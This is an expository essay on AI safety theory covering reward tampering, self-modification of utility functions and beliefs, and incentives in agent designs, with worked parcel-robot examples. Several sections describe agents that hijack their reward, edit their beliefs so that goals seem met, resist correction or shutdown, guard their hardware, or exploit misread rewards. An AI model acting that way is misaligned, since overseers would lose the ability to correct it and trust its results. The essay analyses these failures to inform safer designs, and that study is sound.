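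Giving an agent a goal about the world may not remove the problem if the agent has to learn that goal from its observations. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that such an agent can't distinguish a message about its goal from what the message refers to. If people send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation could prove it wrong, so it has a reason to take control of the reward.

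### Three ways to value a rewrite

The delusion box changes what an agent observes. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues instead let the agent change itself. Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. They let the agent make any such change at any time, deliberately exaggerating what a real system could do.

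Three kinds of agent are defined by their formulas for *Q*, the value of an action. In these formulas, *h*′ is the history after the next observation. The present utility function and policy are *u*ₜ and π, and the action installs *u*ₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁. *E* is the expected value under the agent's beliefs, and *V* is the value of everything that comes later. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later utility counts for less.

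- Hedonistic: *Q* = *E*[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]
- Ignorant: *Q* = *E*[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]
- Realistic: *Q* = *E*[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, πₜ₊₁)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function but predicts its later actions as though its policy could not change. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the actions its modified successor would take.

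The chess agent that can reset its utility function to return 1 in every situation illustrates the difference. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that, by the original function, good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, while the agent's careless play after a reset earns only 0.1. Good play then has a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of resetting it | Choice |
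|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Resets |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 at every step after the reset, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well after the reset, so the value stays at 5. The realistic agent gets 0.5 for the good move it submits along with the reset, plus 0.9 times the successor's total of 1.

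Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, they prove that no policy is better than one that always resets the utility function to 1 (Theorem 14). Utility is at most 1 at each step, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ). The resetting policy reaches that limit whatever else the agent does in the world. The agent can therefore perform arbitrarily badly by its original utility function, which the paper uses to measure actual performance.

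Theorem 15 is about two plans that differ only in the modification they make at one step. An ignorant agent values both plans equally because it predicts the same later moves, observations and utility for each. It therefore has no incentive either to modify itself or to avoid doing so. In one of the paper's examples of self-modification, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would not take into account that the damage would worsen its later decisions.

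Theorem 16 states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also choose optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the current policy is optimal, and consider a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability and predicts what the successor would do, so installing the successor has a strictly lower expected value than making the same move and keeping the original policy. An optimal agent therefore won't install it. Any policy it does install must choose optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

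The guarantee covers only situations that can arise from the agent's own choices, so a successor might still have a bad plan for a situation it will never reach. Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because its value function is defined as expected utility under the original function. But the theorem also shows that this performance survives any chain of rewrites. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* assumed that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and let the agent break ties in any way.

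*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives a human example of realistic evaluation. Hibbard writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict that addiction would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that future by his current values.

Theorem 16 does not rule out tampering with the agent's observations. A realistic chess agent will leave its utility function alone, but if that function refers to a reward on the screen, the agent might still alter the chessboard program to display a higher reward. Ring and Orseau similarly remark that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, could still use the delusion box, because doing so requires no rewrite. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's learned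 model of the world instead of its observations. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent treats rewards as evidence about the right utility function and may take only certain actions.

### Carrying the argument over to beliefs

All three theorems assume that the agent cannot tamper with its beliefs. Assumption 8 of the paper requires that neither the utility functions nor the agent's predictions of its observations depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. Belief tampering removes that integrity, but the arguments behind the theorems extend to it fairly naturally.

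Suppose an action can install new beliefs as well as make a move. Under future-belief evaluation, the agent scores each future step with the beliefs it will hold by then. This corresponds to the hedonistic agent, with beliefs in place of utility functions. If some imaginable state of the world would completely satisfy the agent's goal, the agent can install the belief that the world is in that state and will stay there. Every step then scores 1 and the total reaches 1/(1 − γ), as in Theorem 14. The utility function has not changed, so the agent still wants the parcel in the box, but it now believes that the parcel is there.

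Current-belief evaluation corresponds to the realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for a realistic agent, changing the utility function is just one way of changing the policy, since it matters only through what later versions of the agent do. The same is true of a change in beliefs if the agent uses its old beliefs to predict the results. The edit replaces a policy that is best by the old beliefs with one that is best by the new beliefs, and the agent compares the two using its old beliefs. The proof of Theorem 16 then works as before, so the agent will not install beliefs that it expects to make its successor act worse.

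The parcel robot's figures fit this pattern. The edit that made it trust good news more than bad was worth 0.725 under future-belief evaluation and 0.50 under current-belief evaluation, compared with 0.54 for no edit. An ignorant robot would also value the edit at 0.54, because it would expect to go back after bad news just as it does now. It would therefore be indifferent to the edit and might change its trust parameter by accident.

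Under this extension, the agent has no more incentive to edit its confidence than to edit its goal. The designer removes the direct incentive by making the agent use its existing beliefs to predict the effects of every edit, but this rule leaves several gaps.

### Where the extension has gaps

Some false beliefs cause no loss, as when a second delivery is worth so little that the robot never goes back. Current-belief evaluation then gives the edit the same value as making no edit, and under Theorem 16 the agent may break such ties arbitrarily. The robot could become badly overconfident without violating the theorem. Requiring the agent to give every observation some probability helps prevent this. If the robot thinks it might one day receive a message that second deliveries have become more valuable, it will expect a small loss from the edit and reject it. Without the requirement, the robot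 could rule out such a message and would then have no reason to reject the edit.

A false belief can also benefit an agent if others respond to it. Suppose customers can read the robot's stored credence, and give extra work worth 0.1 to any robot whose credence never drops below one half. The edited robot now averages 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, more than the honest robot's 0.54. Current-belief evaluation correctly favours the edit, since the extra work is real. Assumption 8 excludes such cases by making the agent's observations independent of its modifications, and *Model-based Utility Functions* assumes in its proof that the environment cannot access the agent's program.

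The most serious gap is that current-belief evaluation protects whatever beliefs the agent already has, including wrong ones. Take the robot with a prior of 0.3 that wrongly trusts its sensor at 0.95, and suppose an engineer offers to write in the correct value of 0.6. The robot expects a "delivered" report 32 per cent of the time, so by its present beliefs its current setting is worth

(0.32 × 0.89) + (0.68 × 0.48) ≈ 0.61

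The corrected robot would always go back for a second delivery and get 0.48. The robot therefore refuses the correction, although its current setting really earns only 0.44. (The earlier figure of 0.67 for its believed value used the real frequency of "delivered" reports, 46 per cent.)

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for goals. A realistic agent will resist attempts to fix a badly specified utility function. If learning would change its utility function, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility, and so remain stuck with a wrong model of the world.

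Ordinary learning is a partial answer. The formal models don't count updating on evidence as self-modification, because the update rule stays the same. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues that his proof doesn't imply that an agent would never improve its predictive model. He says an agent can't use its existing model's predictions to judge a better model, and must instead compare models by how well they fit its past observations. The parcel robot could do this by counting "delivered" reports, but no count will help if it has already ruled out the possibility that its sensor is poor.

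Even this answer depends on the agent keeping its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues that a series of self-edits can enlarge or reshape an agent's set of hypotheses until a limited number of corrections no longer generalises to new cases. People could keep giving feedback, but it would have less and less effect.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to remove an agent's preference for keeping its goal without creating a preference for changing it. To test for the second preference, it caps the value of a state in which the goal has changed at the value of the same state with the goal preserved, and checks whether the agent's best actions change. If they do, the agent stood to gain by changing its goal. A similar cap on belief edits would remove the reward for a comforting edit. But the two values being compared would still depend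 on someone's beliefs, and in the engineer's case the robot's beliefs are faulty.

Real agents also make mistakes, but Theorem 16 assumes they don't. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that its conclusion fails for agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, use an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future wrongly. Self-modification can then make performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned. An inaccurate model matters most here, because an agent that uses a slightly wrong model to rate an edit may install a worse model, which it then uses to rate the next edit.

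*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models this kind of unreliability. The agent uses records of its failures to generate changes to itself, and each attempt is random and may produce no valid change. Every change it adopts alters the agent that will generate the next one. The paper assumes that the mix of tasks users bring doesn't depend on the agent, which keeps the measure of performance fixed while the agent changes, whereas a robot that scores itself by its own credences has no such fixed measure.

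Current-belief evaluation also requires the agent to foresee what an edit will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that it knows, and call relaxing this assumption an important next step. An agent that doesn't realise a file contains its own trust parameter is in the same position as the ignorant agent, whatever formula its designer intended. An agent that tries to prove its successor trustworthy faces a further obstacle related to Löb's theorem in logic.

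Finally, beliefs and goals may be harder to separate than they are in the formulas. If the robot has learned what counts as "in the box", it could widen that category to include the chute. The wording of its goal and its belief about where the parcel is would stay the same, but the robot would now count the delivery as done. Current evaluation deals with this only if the agent judges the change by the old meaning of "in the box".

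### Simulations in a small grid

Majha and colleagues tested some of these predictions with AIXIjs, a program that runs scaled-down approximations of AIXI in simple environments. Their environment was a square grid, between 7 and 20 tiles wide, with walls and a dispenser that gave a reward with a fixed probability when the agent stepped on it. The agent lost a little reward for moving and more for hitting a wall. It knew the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's position.

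One tile was blue, and stepping on it changed how the agent worked. AIXIjs already included a version in which the tile replaced every later reward with roughly the largest whole number the program could handle, about 10¹⁶. Majha and colleagues added three more versions. In the first, the tile rewrote the reward function so that every state gave the maximum reward. In the second, it replaced the agent's observations so that the agent seemed to be surrounded by reward dispensers. In the third, it rewrote the observation function so that every tile seemed to contain a dispenser.

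Agents with limited computing power did not always find the opportunity. When the experimenters set the planning horizon high enough, the agents consistently went to the blue tile. The paper illustrates this with pictures and a sample run but gives no success rates.

These results confirm that the planning program does what the theory predicts, which is useful but modest. The experimenters supplied the blue tile and chose its effect, and a reward of 10¹⁶ would outweigh almost anything else on the grid. More importantly, the agents counted whatever reward they would receive after the change, which makes them hedonistic by construction in the version that rewrites the reward function. The experiment did not include a planner that scored the future with its original reward function, which would have had no reason to step on the tile.

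A simulation of belief tampering would have the same problem. A programmer could add a grid-world tile that sets the agent's credence in success to 1. Whether the agent used the tile would depend on whether the program predicted future reward with the old credence or the new one, and the programmer would have to choose that in advance. The simulation could therefore show that the code works as intended, but not which kind of evaluation a large trained system would end up with.

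Majha and colleagues write that if an agent updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, its actions seem unable to influence its beliefs improperly, but they are unsure whether this holds. Conservation of expected evidence suggests a partial answer, since it limits what an agent can expect to gain by gathering evidence but not what it can write to its own memory.

### What the agent does after the edit

Researchers disagree about how dangerous an agent would be once it had secured a perfect score. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its false rewards and becomes hard to stop. They add that it might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and they do not settle which conditions would lead to each outcome.

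Ring and Orseau give the most precise argument for the survival-seeking outcome. They let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code and, for simplicity, allow only one alternative program, a "simpleton" that always sets the delusion box to output 0. A reward-seeking agent that uses the box well then receives a reward of 1 at every step if its code is intact and 0 if it isn't. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. The strict result holds for an agent that already knows its environment and can still observe it while using the box.

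An agent that seeks to survive need not be aggressive. Ring and Orseau show that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, because it never again tries an action that might lead to its code being deleted, even if the action has become harmless. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The opposing view is that an agent able to edit its reward can also edit its expectations. It would have no reason to take over a power station to prevent a shutdown if it could more easily set the predicted chance of a shutdown to zero. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has joked that no superintelligent machine will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. If that is right, easily hacked rewards might even make AI safer, since a system would learn to satisfy itself, and stop, before it became capable enough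 to be dangerous.

Whether the agent makes this second edit also depends on which beliefs it uses to evaluate it. Suppose an agent has fixed its reward at 1 per step, discounts at 0.9, and believes there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that its operators will cut the reward off for good. Its future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. If it could lower the risk to 1 per cent by guarding its hardware, its future would be worth about 9.2, so it would give up anything less than 3.9 in discounted reward to do so. If it instead sets the predicted risk to zero, its future is worth 10 according to the edited forecast but still 5.3 according to the present one, because the operators are just as likely to act.

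An agent can thus use present or edited beliefs to forecast the future, and a present or edited utility function to score it. The combinations behave differently:

| | Forecasts with present beliefs | Forecasts with edited beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores with present utility function** | Keeps its goal and beliefs, and resists correction | Keeps its goal and edits its beliefs so that the goal seems met |
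| **Scores with edited utility function** | Edits its goal, then guards the edit | Can edit either, and may then predict no threat to guard against |

The safety-valve argument works only if the agent forecasts with edited beliefs. A reward-seeking planner would more naturally forecast with its existing model, since that is what planning with a model ordinarily means. If its reward comes from outside, trial and error wouldn't teach it to edit its expectations either, because a more optimistic forecast brings no extra reward. So among agents that pursue an external reward, one that guards its false reward seems more likely than one that forecasts with edited beliefs, though this is a judgement about designs and nobody has observed it.

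Even the chess agent's behaviour depends on details that the theorem leaves out. If, after resetting its utility function to return 1 everywhere, the agent judges outcomes by that function alone, it will rate being restored to its old function as highly as anything else and have no reason to resist. If it stays hedonistic, it will foresee lower scores after a restoration and try to prevent one. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibility that somebody else changes the function back, so their model doesn't determine which of these would happen.

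Relying on passive failure also has a practical problem. Developers would treat a system that satisfies itself and stops as a broken product. They would block the shortcut it used and train another system, repeating this until one did something useful or found a shortcut they couldn't block. An agent might also start other programs to protect its reward before it lost interest in the world, and those programs would keep running.

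*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tentatively proposes designing for the milder outcome. Under this proposal, if training does teach a model to cheat for reward, developers would steer it toward a specially designed set of harmless reward-seeking traits. They could then easily satisfy the resulting motive when the model is in use, which might reduce both its cheating and the chance that it seeks power over the long term. The proposal works only if the motive can be satisfied. It would fail for an agent that treats every remaining risk to its reward as worth reducing, like the one that would give up as much as 3.9 for better protection.

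## Rewards computed from the agent's own beliefs

Most of Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because their utility depends on what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead. This removes the usual motive for faking observations, but the agent's utility then depends on a model stored in its own memory.

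### Utility defined over a learned model

Hibbard's calculation has two steps. The agent first looks for the model *q* that best explains its history *h*, the record of everything it has done and observed. The best model has the highest product of two numbers: the probability it gives to that history, and a prior probability that favours shorter programs. The agent then considers how the hidden parts of the world might have developed under *q*, scores each possibility, and weights the scores by their probabilities:

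*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

Each *z* is one possible course of hidden events. The parcel robot considers only two, a parcel in the box and a jammed parcel, so its utility is again its credence that the parcel is in the box.

If the robot tapes a leaf across the beam, its history contains both the taping and the "delivered" report, so the report doesn't change its utility. This works only if the utility function accounts for the agent's actions, and Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's agents had utility functions that ignored actions.

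The robot also loses information by faking the report. With the earlier figures, its average would fall from 0.54 to 0.50, the same as with no sensor.

Hibbard gives two small examples of the same effect. In one, the agent observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining step, for an average of 0.875. An agent that uses the delusion box to overwrite its observations loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so the agent chooses not to use the box. Hibbard acknowledges that the examples are not a proof about a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to watch. The same is true of a parcel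 robot that can't go back for a second delivery, so it has no reason either to tape the beam or to keep it clear.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can't refer to any particular part of that model. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and letting the agent match it to structures in the model it learns. The match may fail, or the model may be wrong. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. He argues that an agent with a model this poor has worse problems than wireheading.

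A wrong model can also raise the utility an agent computes. Hibbard explains that his agents keep observing because they need to "sharpen the probabilities" in the formula. But the formula gives the same result if the sharper probabilities are unjustified. In the example with the four-step variable, a model edited to treat every guess as certainly right would produce a utility of 1 at every step, even though the agent would still be right only 87.5 per cent of the time if it kept observing and half the time if it stopped. Hibbard's proof avoids this because his agent forecasts the results of its actions with the model it already has, which is current-belief evaluation. Under future-belief evaluation, editing the model would serve the agent better than tampering with the sensor.

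### Paths from action to reward

Causal influence diagrams help to work out which parts of a system an agent has reason to influence. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles are other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the second, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

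*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which then affect what the user clicks on. The designers want the system to use only the direct effect, but the indirect effect may give it a reason to manipulate the user.

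In general, an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. For diagrams with a single decision, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also proves that whenever such a path exists, some set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram will create the incentive. The system in question may have different probabilities and payoffs, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Even if the incentive exists, the agent may not intend to influence the variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an incentive concerns whether the best policy would benefit from controlling a variable, while an intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

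Under a second rule, if a variable affects reward only through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. In an example with a fitness tracker, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) finds that the agent has an incentive to control a person's physical activity directly, but has reason to influence the step count and the tracker's firmware only for the information they provide.

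For the parcel robot, the paths that could cause trouble are:

- with a reward for "delivered" reports: action → sensor → report → reward
- with a belief-based reward: action → sensor → report → belief → reward
- also with a belief-based reward: action → predictive model → belief → reward

Switching to a belief-based reward adds a step to the path through the sensor but doesn't remove it, so the diagram alone can't show that the robot no longer has an incentive to tape the beam. That conclusion depends on the robot's update rule, which gives no weight to a report from a sensor the robot knows it has taped. The switch also creates the path through the predictive model, and a designer has to deal with that path separately.

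### The first argument that belief tampering doesn't pay

The earlier and revised versions of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treat this path differently. In the earlier version's section "Belief Tampering", Everitt and colleagues compare the worry to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would let someone believe the world is perfect. They conclude that none of the agents in the paper has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs, because an agent chooses each action using its present beliefs, and the action can change only its later beliefs.

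To plan, the agent infers the present state of the world from its history, simulates each policy with its present model, and adds up the rewards for the simulated states. It never predicts what it will believe later. A footnote describes how to build an agent that would tamper. That agent would predict its future mental states, work out what it will believe in each, and assign rewards to those beliefs.

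In the earlier version, Everitt and colleagues could not easily check the argument with a diagram. A causal influence diagram already represents the agent's beliefs about its situation, so adding those beliefs would mean drawing the diagram as a node within itself. They used the agent's memory as a stand-in. The only path from the memory at the second step to the reward at the third runs through the agent's own second action, so by the second rule the agent has reason only to make its memory more informative. Forgetting an inconvenient fact would make it less informative. They add that memory covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all of them. For instance, an agent could edit its update rule without changing any record in its memory.

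Some learning systems seem to be a counterexample. One component models the world, and another searches for a policy that scores well in that model, often finding policies that exploit the model's mistakes. Everitt and colleagues reply that whether this contradicts their claim depends on what counts as the agent. The world model is part of the policy-searching component's environment, so that component may well have an incentive to exploit the model, but their claim is about the two components together. They expect this failure to be relatively mild, since a policy that works only in a faulty model will usually make the agent ineffective.

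The numerical example in the earlier version involves a belief about the goal. A user wants either rocks or diamonds. An expert truthfully says which, and a fool always says rocks. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it gathers whatever it was last told the user wants. Gathering a rock always succeeds, while gathering a diamond succeeds one time in four. The user wants diamonds, the expert has already said so, and the agent has two moves left. It can try for diamonds twice, or ask the fool and then gather a rock.

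| How the agent scores its plans | Diamonds twice | Fool, then rock | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the latest advice at each step | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Asks the fool |
| By the advice it already has | 0.5 | 0 | Diamonds |
| By what the user actually wants, with advice as evidence | 0.5 | 0 | Diamonds |

The first agent consults the fool because it wants to hold the opinion that the fool will give it. This is future-belief evaluation applied to a belief about what the user wants. The agent in the last row gets the right answer only because its designer gave it the correct trust parameter for each adviser, so it knows the fool would say "rocks" regardless.

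### One belief written in two ways

The revised version has no section on belief tampering and drops the blanket claim. It adopts Hibbard's proposal under the name "belief-based rewards", and the reward function now takes the agent's belief state as input. The planning procedure predicts the agent's future belief states and adds up their rewards. This sounds much like the earlier footnote's recipe for a tampering agent, except that the agent generates those future belief states with its *present* predictive model. No action can alter that model, because it was in place before the agent acted.

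The revised diagrams also include a separate node for the predictive model at each step. This reveals a problem that was not apparent in the earlier version. A belief state is a set of numbers, and different models may use different numbers for the same belief. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9).

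Suppose that in state 1 a parcel is in the box, in state 2 a parcel is jammed, and the reward function returns the first number.

| What the robot believes | Written by the first model | Reward | Written by the second model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent sure the parcel is in the box | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90 per cent sure the parcel is jammed | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

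Under the first model the robot gets more reward by delivering parcels, and under the second it gets more by jamming them. The parcel, the evidence, the robot's confidence and the reward function are the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues note that further training could produce this change of model, so it doesn't have to come from tampering. The risk seems greatest when the belief state is the internal state of a neural network, because training doesn't ordinarily require any particular number in the network to keep its meaning.

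Changing the reward function to match the second model would solve the problem, but someone has to know that the coding has changed. If the second model comes with a reward function that returns the second number, the robot goes on delivering parcels.

### Rocks, diamonds and false pictures

Everitt and colleagues illustrate belief-based rewards with a gridworld, a small simulated world made of square tiles. The agent must bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area, and it pushes both by walking into them. It sees only four tiles at a time, and an ordinary reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area.

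Two special tiles corrupt the agent's view. Each time the agent steps on the first, a false diamond appears in one of the four tiles it can see. The second adds false rocks in the same way. The false images stay in the agent's view as it moves, but if it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. The agent can get the most reward from its observations by visiting the false-diamond tile until its view is full of diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

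With a belief-based reward, this plan fails if the agent's belief state tracks the real diamonds. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can, because the agent's view is accurate at first and the agent can always clear it later. A model trained to predict observations therefore does better if it tracks where the real diamonds are, since they will reappear once the false ones are gone. Given such a belief state, some reward function will encourage the agent to gather diamonds.

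That last step is only a claim that a suitable reward function exists. No agent was trained in this world, and the paper lists testing these designs as an important next step. The argument also depends on the false images being removable. If they were permanent, a model trained only to predict observations could predict them well without representing the real diamonds, and the reward function would have no representation of those diamonds to use.

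### Planning around a change of model, or ignoring it

An agent that expects its predictive model to change can take the change into account when it plans, or it can plan as if it will always use its present model. Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent "TI-considering" and the second "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency of an agent's preferred behaviour to change over time. TI-considering agents resemble agents that use the realistic value function from the formal models, and TI-ignoring agents resemble those that use the ignorant one.

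The considering agent knows that its later self will choose actions with whatever predictive model it has by then. Its present action can therefore affect its reward through the next model, which influences its next action, and through that action its belief as the present model would calculate it, on which the reward depends. Claim 8 of the paper is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, that is, to preserve it as a means of getting reward.

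The ignoring agent predicts its later actions as though its present model would choose them, so no causal path runs through later models to its reward. Claim 9 is that this agent has no instrumental goal to preserve or change its predictive model. The designer must also make sure that the agent doesn't expect its later self to treat the new model as a source of information about the world.

Both claims depend on two assumptions:

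- The reward function is fixed. Otherwise the considering agent could protect its objective in another way, by letting the model change and altering the reward function to match.
- The predictive model is private, which means that neither the model nor the beliefs it produces directly affect the world. Customers who hire robots with high credences, as in an earlier example, would violate this assumption.

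Suppose an engineer's update is about to swap the order of the two numbers in the parcel robot's belief state. The unchanged reward function would then score certainty that the parcel is in the box as certain failure. A second delivery would produce that certainty, so the updated robot would never go back, and would average 0.50 by the original measure instead of 0.54. A considering robot foresees this and would give up anything less than 0.04 to block the update. An ignoring robot values its future at 0.54 either way, so it lets the engineer proceed and then does worse than it predicted.

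In this case the considering robot is right to object. But it would also object to a better predictive model if its current beliefs gave that model a lower value, as with the robot that refused to have its trust parameter corrected. Everitt and colleagues show the same trade-off for reward functions in another version of the gridworld, where the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks and a user can correct it. The considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Which design is better depends on whether accidental damage or blocked corrections would be worse.

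Hibbard had noticed the same difficulty by 2015. He wanted agents to keep updating both their learned model and the utility function they derive from it, because a learned model is always an approximation. But he pointed out that an agent may calculate that it can best satisfy its current, approximate utility function by removing those updates from its own design.

The training method can determine which of the two types an agent becomes, so a designer may not get to choose. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of the SARSA algorithm produce considering agents, while Q-learning may produce ignoring ones. SARSA learns the value of an action from what the agent actually did next, which includes the effects of any modification. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the best action available, even if it won't.

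### Belief states that the reward function misreads

Claim 9 deals with exploitation through the predictive model, but the agent may still exploit the reward function itself. A belief-based reward function must determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed its task. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the function gives the wrong result for some belief states, the agent may seek out those states.

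The agent can do this without believing anything false. Suppose the parcel robot's belief state is the internal state of a neural network, and its designers have trained a reward function to recognise "parcel in the box" from examples. None of the examples showed a parcel wedged in the mouth of the box, and the reward function happens to give 0.95 to the belief state the robot has when it sees one. The robot knows that a wedged parcel isn't in the box. It also correctly predicts that wedging the parcel will earn 0.95, compared with an average of 0.54 for doing the task properly, so it wedges every parcel it can.

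Current-belief evaluation doesn't help here, because the robot's current beliefs are accurate and lead it to choose wedging. Ignoring future changes to the model doesn't help either. A robot that considers those changes may be worse than one that ignores them, since it would also resist any retraining that stopped its belief states from being misread.

In this case, the robot's credence that the parcel is in the box is near 0, and so is the true value. The error is in how the reward is computed from the credence, so this is closer to exploiting a badly specified goal than to belief tampering. For a designer, though, the result is much the same as if the robot had edited its credence, because the robot gets a high reward without delivering the parcel.

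Everitt and colleagues see some reason for optimism, because an agent that leaves its predictive model alone will keep using the same belief state for the same situation. A designer can then at least hope to learn how the agent's belief states represent situations. If the agent could rewrite the model freely, these representations might change faster than anyone could learn them. Even stable representations may be hard to interpret, though. The reward function has to identify the right concept in the agent's model, such as beliefs about real diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds, even in situations its designers did not anticipate. An agent that searches widely for reward will tend to find the situations where the reward function gives the most reward, and in some of these the reward is likely to be a mistake.

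One possible safeguard is to check the belief state against the full record of actions and observations. A belief state summarises that record and can't add information to it, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that the best reward functions may use both. For the parcel robot, the record would show that it stopped pushing while the parcel was still sticking out of the box, provided a sensor had detected this.

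They also suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the task is complete, which gives it a reason to gather decisive evidence. This amounts to a credence threshold, so the agent can again choose tests that bring its credence just over the threshold. With a prior of 0.5, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 would raise the robot's best chance of being rewarded this way from about 0.56 to about 0.83.

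## When an agent should trust its own future reasoning

Whenever the parcel robot postpones a decision until after the sensor report, it relies on a credence it doesn't yet have. Its later reasoning is a source of evidence, like the sensor, and the robot needs a trust parameter for it. With a prior of 0.5 and a second delivery worth 0.48, the robot averages 0.54 if it leaves the choice to an honest later self and 0.50 if it commits now. If it trusts its later self too little to wait, it loses an average of 0.04.

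Too much trust can lead to larger losses. When a second delivery is worth 0.9, the robot loses 0.15 on average if it leaves the choice to a later self that trusts good news more than bad, instead of committing to the delivery now.

### Confidence an agent can see coming

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of complete self-trust called the reflection principle. In symbols,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r*

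where P₀ is the agent's present credence and P₁ its credence at some later time. If the robot learns that tomorrow it will be 80 per cent confident of a delivery, and learns nothing else, it should be 80 per cent confident today. Conservation of expected evidence follows from this rule.

*Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen 1991) gives the best-known counterexample to the reflection principle. A drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the reflection principle, someone who knows he will take the drug should already be 99 per cent confident that he can fly. But his later confidence will come from the drug, so it isn't evidence about whether he can fly. The robot is in the same position if it knows that a routine will overwrite its credence with 0.99 tonight.

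*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) sorts the counterexamples into six kinds. In some of them, the agent later has too little confidence. A person eating spaghetti may expect to forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Her later credence of 0.1 is no reason to doubt what is on her plate now. In another case, a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches a city over the mountains or by sea. If he goes by sea, his guides will replace his memories with memories of the mountains. A traveller who crosses the mountains keeps his real memories, but on arrival he can be only 50 per cent confident of them. A robot that habitually overwrote bad reports would have the same problem, because even its genuine records of "delivered" would stop being evidence.

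On Briggs's account, an agent should defer fully to its later credence only if it is certain of two things: that it will update by Bayes' rule, and that the evidence it updates on will be true. Otherwise it should correct for the distortion it expects:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − *D*

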